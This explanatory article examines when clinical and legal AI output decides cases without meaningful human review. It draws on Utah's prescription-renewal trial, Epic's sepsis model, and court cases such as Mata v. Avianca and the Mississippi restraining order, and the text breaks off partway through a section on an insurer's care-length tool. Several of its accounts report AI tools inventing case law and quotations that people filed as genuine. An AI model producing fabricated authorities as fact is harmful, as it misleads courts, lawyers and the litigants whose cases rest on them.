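# Keeping a human in the loop in clinical and legal work: when a model's output should not decide alone

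## What does it mean for a model's output to decide alone?

A human is in the loop when a person must approve, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect in a particular case. The opposite is an independent decision tool, whose output settles a case without any person's own judgement of that case. Doctors, insurers, lawyers and judges now take advice from AI models, and many laws and professional policies let the output inform a decision but reserve the decision itself for a person. Some systems are designed to be independent decision tools. Others become so because the person whose job is to check them does not really check. The same software, producing the same output, can therefore be used in either way, depending on what people do with the output.

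Prescription renewals in Utah are a clinical example. In January 2026 the state began letting patients renew some medicines through Doctronic, a company whose AI system asks about the patient's condition, side effects and other drugs, then determines whether a renewal is appropriate. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards, when the patient may already have the tablets. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals a month. (Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a clinical AI newsletter article, applies the two thresholds to each group of medicines separately.) The system might produce the same answer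 for patient 200 and patient 2,000, but the first is a recommendation to a doctor, while the second becomes a prescription without a doctor approving it first.

Courts offer a parallel when they decide whether to hold an arrested person until trial. Many American courts consult a risk assessment, which scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. The judge usually makes the final decision (American Constitution Society, 2018). In Kentucky, judges once made the bail decision for everyone under arrest, but under a reform introduced between 2013 and 2017, people with low scores whom police had arrested for certain misdemeanours went free automatically (Albright, 2025). The state still runs two tracks. Pretrial staff use the risk assessment and state supreme court orders to establish whether a defendant qualifies for release under a standing protocol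 or must go before a judge (Kentucky Court of Justice, 2026). A judge treats a low score as one piece of evidence, but when the charge is eligible, a low score is enough for release without a judge. Only release is automated, since anyone who does not qualify goes before a judge.

### Advising, acting first and acting unreviewed

The stages of the Utah trial match three arrangements that recur in both fields. A system may advise, and nothing happens until a person acts on its output. It may act first and have a person review the action later. Or it may act without anyone reviewing individual cases, while someone monitors its overall performance.

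Later review can still help the individual if a physician spots a bad renewal in time to telephone the patient, but reviewing only a sample will miss most bad renewals. Suppose that each month's 1,000 renewals include 10 that a doctor would have refused. On average, a 5% sample will include one of these every two months, and a 10% sample will include one a month. Over enough months, sampling may reveal a problem with the system, but nearly all of the patients with a wrong renewal will have taken the medicine without a doctor ever looking at their case.

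Product labels do not reliably indicate which of these arrangements applies. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to describing AI in medical billing codes, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without interpreting it. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, and autonomous software interprets the data by itself. "Autonomous" therefore describes how the software reaches a conclusion, not who acts on it. At the guide's Level I of autonomy, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must implement or reject. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the software's action before it happens, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a physician intervenes.

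Only Level I of the American Medical Association's AI taxonomy keeps a human in the loop. At Level II, the effect on the patient is the same whether the physician never sees the alert or reads it and agrees. The association revised the taxonomy in May 2026, partly because physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves and when it could stand on its own, according to its *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that Utah officials drafted a law in November 2026 that sorts clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides.

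### When advice becomes the decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The name implies that a person makes the decision, which is true only if that person can override the software by departing from its recommendation. For review to be meaningful, a person must examine the specific output for the specific patient or litigant before it takes effect, and must have the time, information and authority to reject it. If any of these conditions is missing, an advisory tool can decide in practice.

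In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, recalls an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for rapid intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. (In the Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, she receives a slow infusion of fluids instead.) The hospital would not discuss the case but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes"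 its staff's judgement. That is a fair description of the software, which only raised a flag. But the protocol and the charge nurse turned the flag into an order, and Hart lacked the authority to overturn it without the physician.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, also received an alert that gave no reasons. She told a reporter that she needed a physician's approval to override the sepsis alert and could face discipline if she was wrong, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said. She drew the patient's blood, and the test came back negative. One negative test does not show that the alert was unreasonable, because any useful screening rule will prompt some tests that find nothing. UC Davis disputes her account of the rules. It says such protocols are recommended, not required, and denies that nurses face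 discipline for an override unless it blatantly breaches standards of care. Both sides may be sincere, because a nurse who believes she could lose her job for an override will treat the alert as binding, whatever the written policy is.

A professional may not have time to review a model's output, even where everyone would welcome an objection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review.

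The same thing could happen in law without any emergency. The American Arbitration Association (2025) offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system drafts a recommended award, "not a final decision", and a trained human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises it if necessary and issues the binding award. An arbitrator who reads only the draft, finds it well argued and signs it has let the draft decide. The parties might see no difference between that award and one from an arbitrator who went back to the documents and judged the dispute.

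### How scores and generated text go wrong

The reviewer's task depends on the kind of output. A traditional risk score is arithmetic on a list of facts. According to the American Constitution Society, designers of a pretrial tool estimate how strongly inputs such as criminal history, age and employment correlate with the outcome they want to predict. They turn the correlations into points, add up a new defendant's points, and classify the defendant as high risk if the total exceeds a cutoff. Newer scores use machine learning and many more inputs, but the result is still a number or a category. It describes how often the outcome occurred among people with similar inputs, and facts outside the inputs cannot affect it. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that medical records leave out, for example, how patients answer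 questions and how they walk.

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, and the software selects one. Training makes the resulting text useful, often accurate and sometimes better than an expert's. But the token probabilities are not the probability that the finished diagnosis or legal argument is correct, and readers normally do not see them.

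Hallucination is fluent model output that is false or invented. For example, a legal citation has a regular form, with party names, a volume, a page and a year, and a model that has learned this form can fill it in for a case that doesn't exist. The invented citation looks like a real one, so the reader has to look it up to know whether the case exists.

A paragraph also takes more work to check than a score. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a doctor can check a flag on a mammogram with little effort by looking at the flagged spot. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez also raises the concern that assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the reviewed studies tested this directly.

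Confidence scores can also mislead. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for each value of p. For example, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, which still leaves one in ten wrong. Calibration alone also does not make a score useful. A program that gave every patient in a hospital the hospital's average risk of sepsis would be calibrated, but it would not help a nurse decide whom to treat.

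A single case cannot show whether a score is calibrated. A patient with a 20% risk of sepsis either develops it or does not, and both outcomes are compatible with the 20%. Checking the score requires counting how many patients with that score develop sepsis. Other measures of accuracy also require many cases, as hospitals learned from a sepsis model supplied by the records company Epic. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed it before any independent evaluation. Sánchez cites a later check of 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. The results imply that about 65 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, so the model would flag about 21 of them along with some 160 who did not have it. Roughly 88% of its alerts were therefore false alarms. Clinicians could not have worked this out because they see alerts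 one patient at a time. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings found improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better.

A score can also predict the wrong thing accurately. In an audit that Sánchez describes, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm failed to select many Black patients who needed the care. It did well at the task its designers had set, but nothing on a clinician's screen would have shown that the task was to predict spending rather than illness.

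People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The FDA calls following bad advice an error of commission and failing to act because there was no prompt an error of omission. Epic's model gave no alert in two-thirds of sepsis cases, which is most dangerous on a ward where staff have come to assume that no alert means no sepsis. Human-factors researchers first described the bias in aviation, and experimenters have since found it among radiologists at every level of experience.

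### Reviewing, refusing and withholding

Discussions of human oversight often run together three safeguards that work in different ways. Doctronic's agreement with Utah contains all of them.

A physician checks each of the early renewals, and pharmacists may send any renewal to a Doctronic physician. This human review is meant to catch errors that a competent person could recognise, and automation bias directly weakens it.

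The decision to refuse an automated process belongs to the person whose case it is. A Doctronic patient may ask for a human physician at any point. The reason need not be accuracy, and a patient may turn down a system that would have been right. Refusal keeps an institution from putting people through an automated process that they do not accept or believe is unsuited to their circumstances. It does not help patients who stay in the process, and it is of little use to those who do not know that a system is involved. Refusal also differs from an override, such as Adam Hart's rejection of one instruction. Nobody had asked his patient whether she wanted an algorithm to screen her.

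A system abstains when it withholds an answer or action it could have given, and it defers when it also sends the case to a named person or service. Doctronic's system must refer a renewal to a physician when the case is too complex, when information conflicts or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. A system can also abstain without deferring. If Doctronic's software cannot match the name on the prescription to the patient, it does not process the renewal and gives the user an email address for technical support, so the patient gets neither a renewal nor a doctor. Hospital alerts can abstain too. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a sepsis model that uses more than 150 patient variables and signals when a complex case is unlike any it has processed before. Abstention is for cases beyond the system's competence, and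 it happens before a plausible wrong answer can sway anyone, including a reviewer.

When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that receives 1,000 cases, answers 800 and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. Its operators can usually lower the selective risk by having it answer fewer cases, which leaves more work for people. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026 and that its AI completed fewer than 600. Coverage would be below 26% if the system had abstained on all the rest, but the figures do not separate referrals from requests that patients abandoned or the system denied.

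Abstention also depends on what the system can detect. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on Doctronic's list, is safe only with blood tests. The software asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that it can access the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If a patient's last blood test called for a different dose and nobody has told the patient, the request can look routine. Once the trial reaches its sampling stage, a physician will probably never see that request.

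## What has happened when lawyers and judges relied on unchecked output?

Unchecked output is easier to trace in court than in a hospital, because opponents read each other's filings and judges publish their reasons. *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in federal court in Manhattan, made the problem famous. The passenger's lawyers had limited access to federal case law, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents against the airline's motion to dismiss. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the passenger's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion. Charlotin notes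 in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, that Castel punished them for failing in their duty to check the filing and for defending the invented cases, as well as for the original error.

Under American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," Castel wrote. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts have started quoting the line to other lawyers. A month before *Mata*, an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man without a lawyer whose submissions cited fictitious authorities.

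### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often they occurred. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers, roughly a third of the total.

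A case normally enters the database only if a court has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, and Charlotin has found the decision. The database therefore misses invented citations that nobody looks up and those that a lawyer withdraws before the judge mentions them. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to search. No one knows how many filings contain AI-written material, so the count does not give an error rate. It also cannot show whether lawyers are more careful than people who represent themselves, since the two groups may use AI to different extents and face different scrutiny.

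British counts have the same limits. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Lee, a barrister, thinks these may be a small fraction of the total because many lower-court rulings go unpublished, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

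The worldwide numbers now seem to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 a quarter. Part of the decline is probably due to the delay between a decision and its discovery. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions in the November total by that day, and Charlotin found some 175 of them later. The counts for recent quarters will probably also rise as he finds more decisions.

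Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Lawyers' use of AI has meanwhile grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. With use growing, even a flat number of cases would suggest fewer invented citations per use.

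### The Mississippi restraining order

Judges have also filed unchecked output. In 2025 Mississippi adopted House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, and on 20 July US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that briefly blocks a law while the court considers the case.

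According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It claimed without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law. It also cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court said, "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist."

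The state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. The state then asked the judge to restore the original so that the record would be complete. On 1 August he refused, called the errors "clerical" and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted", as reported in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

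The corrected order still cited an invented case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Reporters at Mississippi Today questioned the citation in a story that News From The States carried. By 30 July, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, had also pointed out that no such case seemed to exist.

Wingate explained himself only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In his reply, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review before publication, including a software citation check that clerks verify. He wrote that an early draft had reached the docket without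 any of this review, and he called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

By that account, an AI-assisted draft blocked a state law for three days before anyone completed the review. A policy against delegating decisions to AI would not have helped, because nobody had meant to delegate this one. Wingate may well have decided to block the law before the clerk opened Perplexity, in which case only the stated reasons were not his own, but a reader of the order could not tell whether he had. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that at the appeal hearing one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

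*Cousins* remained in the order even after the court corrected it in response to a complaint about accuracy, which the skipped review does not explain. Wingate did not mention the case in his letter. The state's complaint, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, concerned the wrong parties, the misquoted law, the unsupported facts and the four unknown people. The chambers may have fixed only those problems. Looking up every case in the order would have exposed *Cousins* within minutes.

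Wingate has since added two checks. A second law clerk independently reviews every draft before it reaches him, and his staff print all cited cases from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach them to the final draft. The printouts are probably the better safeguard against invented cases, because staff can't print a case that isn't in Westlaw, whereas a tired clerk could skim over a false citation.

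Wingate had meanwhile replaced the short restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated that injunction and reassigned the case to a different judge. In the court's opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least", according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Only two of the three judges supported that criticism, because Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and moved the case. The panel could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

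The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime, so much of the harm from the errors fell on the plaintiffs, who had not made them. They might have lost the injunction anyway, since the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

On 23 July 2025, the day of Wingate's correction, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case after the defendants' lawyers found false quotations in it. A law school intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT for research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). An unnamed source quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee said that this opinion, too, had been released by accident before review. Both chambers had a review process, but neither process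 prevented an unreviewed draft from being docketed.

### The prosecutor's invented precedent

In England, a false citation got past a second official. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a boy accused of a serious sexual offence at the age of 11 challenged the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting him. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, made the decision on 21 April 2026 and compiled the written record. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS did not disclose the record until 7 October, when the boy's lawyers found that it referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist.

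Dhillon said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the principles in her record did not come from that case either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge on 29 October, as Rose (2026) recounts in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The judges decided the case on whether any principle in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the court rejected her criticisms of the others. The court did not establish where *R v J* came from. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understands it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

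The High Court could assess the prosecutor's conclusion separately from its false support because the dispute was about law, and judges can find the right authority for themselves. They cannot find the facts for themselves when a witness is invented or a claim about what three universities did is unsupported. Even on a point of law, no one can know whether an invented citation is harmless until someone does the research that whoever cited it skipped. A boy's prosecution went ahead for more than five months before anyone outside the CPS had the chance to do that research.

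According to the AI Incident Database, the CPS had already cited two nonexistent authorities in an extradition case, in grounds of opposition dated June 2025, and blamed inadequate verification by a reviewing lawyer. A junior barrister carried the two cases over into a later document. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed. They were discovered before the full hearing in February 2026 and did not affect the outcome. At least three people could have looked the cases up earlier, and each may have assumed that someone else had.

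### Real cases, wrongly used

The standard technical remedy for invented citations is retrieval. Software turns the lawyer's question into a search of a legal database and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant, along with the question. The model can then cite cases from those passages instead of producing a plausible citation from memory. Software can also check the finished brief. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags those it can't find. A missing match does not prove that a case is invented, since no database is complete, but the flags help the lawyer see which citations to check.

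Checking whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for is harder than checking whether it exists. The search may return a case that uses the right words about a different rule, a case that a later court has overturned, or a passage from a dissent. Suppose an opinion reads: "The tenant argues that notice by email is sufficient. We disagree." If the software retrieves only the first sentence, the model may cite a real case, at the right page, for the opposite of what the court decided, and the citation would still pass every automatic test of whether the case exists.

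The early incidents included such errors too. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresentations of case law alongside the fabrications. Neals's withdrawn decision described motions to dismiss as denied when the courts had granted them.

In a 2024 study called *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieved material from the companies' own databases. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it, so a tool could hallucinate without inventing a case. Those rates are now out of date, because the models behind such products have improved a great deal.

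Newer tests involve harder tasks. In 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested how well models write whole briefs. The test used real federal cases, and in part of it the models could search CourtListener. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These failures are not comparable with the Stanford percentages, because writing a brief involves many more choices than answering a question. They are also much harder to spot than a fake case. A reviewer can find decisions that are no longer good law by using a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, but must know the client and the dispute to notice a needless concession.

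Some misuse does not involve citations. In one of the 25 cases the Bureau found, which concerned an assault, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it refused the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. The statement needed to be in the mother's own words, and no database could have checked that.

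### What does a duty to verify achieve?

Lawyers already had to check their authorities before language models existed, and regulators and courts have since confirmed that this duty covers AI output. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee told lawyers to understand the limits of their tools and to verify the results, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. In England, the leading authority is the High Court's judgment of 6 June 2025 in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough*, which dealt with false citations in two separate cases. The court decided that the facts did not justify contempt proceedings, but warned that misuse of AI has "serious implications for the administration of justice", as Carter and Kher note in *AI & access to justice*. The court listed penalties ranging from public criticism to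 contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

The duty's clearest effect is to settle who is responsible. In the extradition case, the CPS accepted that AI may have been the immediate source of the error but told the judge that "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify", according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. A lawyer cannot shift the blame to a software company, and a client knows whom to hold to account. Whether the duty also makes people check depends on how much work checking takes and whether they think it is needed.

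Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and each takes ten minutes to read properly. At $300 an hour, reading them all takes $1,500 of a lawyer's time. If there is a 1% chance that an unchecked brief contains a false citation and the court notices, a fine the size of the one in *Mata* adds an expected cost of only $50. Damage to a lawyer's reputation, or a complaint to the bar, will usually matter far more than the fine. The calculation also depends on the type of error. Software can now check in moments whether all 30 cases exist, so even a weak threat should make lawyers check that. Reading the cases still takes five hours, and a court is less likely to notice when a lawyer hasn't done it.

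Threats also do little to deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. If the Guardian's account is right, Dhillon may have thought she was reading search results. The CPS already required a person to check AI output, but employees have no reason to apply that rule if they don't realise a text came from an AI. After the incident, the CPS reminded staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources, Закон і Бізнес reports. That instruction is better designed because staff can follow it without knowing what produced the text.

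People without lawyers, who account for most of the recorded cases, have no law licence to lose. Many turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer, and they may never have heard of *Mata* or *Ayinde*. The penalties they face have varied widely. The court in Western Australia imposed none, while in June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal costs. Heavy penalties could deter some careless filings, but they could also deter people with good claims. A free citation checker would probably help these litigants more than another warning.

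Sanctions have therefore not stopped the filings, though they may have prevented some. Charlotin attributes the fall in his counts during 2026 to better models, but greater caution among lawyers or wider use of citation checkers could also explain it. His data cannot separate these causes, because court decisions do not record the invented cases that lawyers find before filing.

In the recorded cases, opposing lawyers tended to find the errors that got through. The airline's lawyers challenged the citations in *Mata*, the state's lawyers found the invented plaintiffs in Mississippi, and the boy's lawyers discovered that *R v J* did not exist. These lawyers had legal training, access to case law and a strong interest in finding mistakes. Someone who faces a landlord or an employer without a lawyer often has only the interest, and may have to trust that the other side has checked its work.

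## What has happened when clinical systems were used to decide?

A wrong output is harder to trace in medicine than in court, because no opposing side reads a patient's chart looking for mistakes. A patient who deteriorates after a missed alert, or who leaves a nursing home too soon, might have done badly anyway. Finding out what a system did usually takes a study of many cases or a lawsuit. Researchers have done such a study of Epic's sepsis model, and families have sued over a tool that an American insurer used to predict how long patients would need nursing care. Utah's medical licensing board objected to Doctronic's prescription renewals before anyone had reported serious harm from them.

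### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The software recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could have it alert staff when the score reached a cutoff. Doctors and nurses still decided on treatment, but hospitals had delegated to the software the choice of which patients deserved a closer look. That choice matters because early treatment of sepsis can save lives.

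*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals and found that it caught only a third of sepsis cases. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 cases. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that this figure ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of the first version.

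An alert helps only if staff would otherwise have acted too late. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one where the alert could have led to earlier treatment. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. The model flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients whose antibiotics were late, compared with a third of all patients with sepsis, so it did worse on the patients for whom staff most needed a prompt.

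One likely reason is that the model's score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor had begun treating a suspected infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. An alert that follows a doctor's order can't serve as a second opinion, even though it counts as a correct prediction.

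Epic disputed the 2021 results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, that the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The false alarms also took up staff time. If clinicians had re-examined patients every time the score passed the cutoff, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. Because most alerts were false, a nurse who ignored every one would usually have been right and saved a lot of time. The researchers counted alerts but did not observe how nurses responded, so the study does not show how many true alerts staff ignored.

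In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the researchers did not check this.

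A nurse could dismiss a false alert in a few minutes, but only the hospital could switch the alerts off. If the model missed a patient, the only safeguard was a clinician who noticed the illness without an alert. Hospitals could have tested the model on their own records from the start, but health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. At Michigan, it wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, about the same as the old version in the 2021 study, but caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The comparison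 is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The second version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

Staff still face many false alarms. At a cutoff that caught 60% of the cases in the study, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. That cutoff ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The study did not test whether the alerts reduced deaths.

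Before deciding whether to use the second version, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran it for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that one cutoff caught 82% of cases, and that clinicians would have had to evaluate almost nine patients for each true case. They also point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, though a nurse could easily assume it does.

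Epic told the health technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that local tuning in the second, current version of its model addresses differences between hospitals, and that the company advises customers to validate models locally. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

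Many Americans receive Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for post-acute care, such as several weeks in a nursing home, until the insurer judges that the patient no longer qualifies. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing them with past patients. Its developer, naviHealth, has been part of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum since 2020.

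An estimate like this can be accurate on average and still be a bad way to decide when to stop paying. If it is the median stay of similar patients, half of them needed longer. Someone has to look at the patient near the end of the predicted stay and decide whether they are one of those who need longer.

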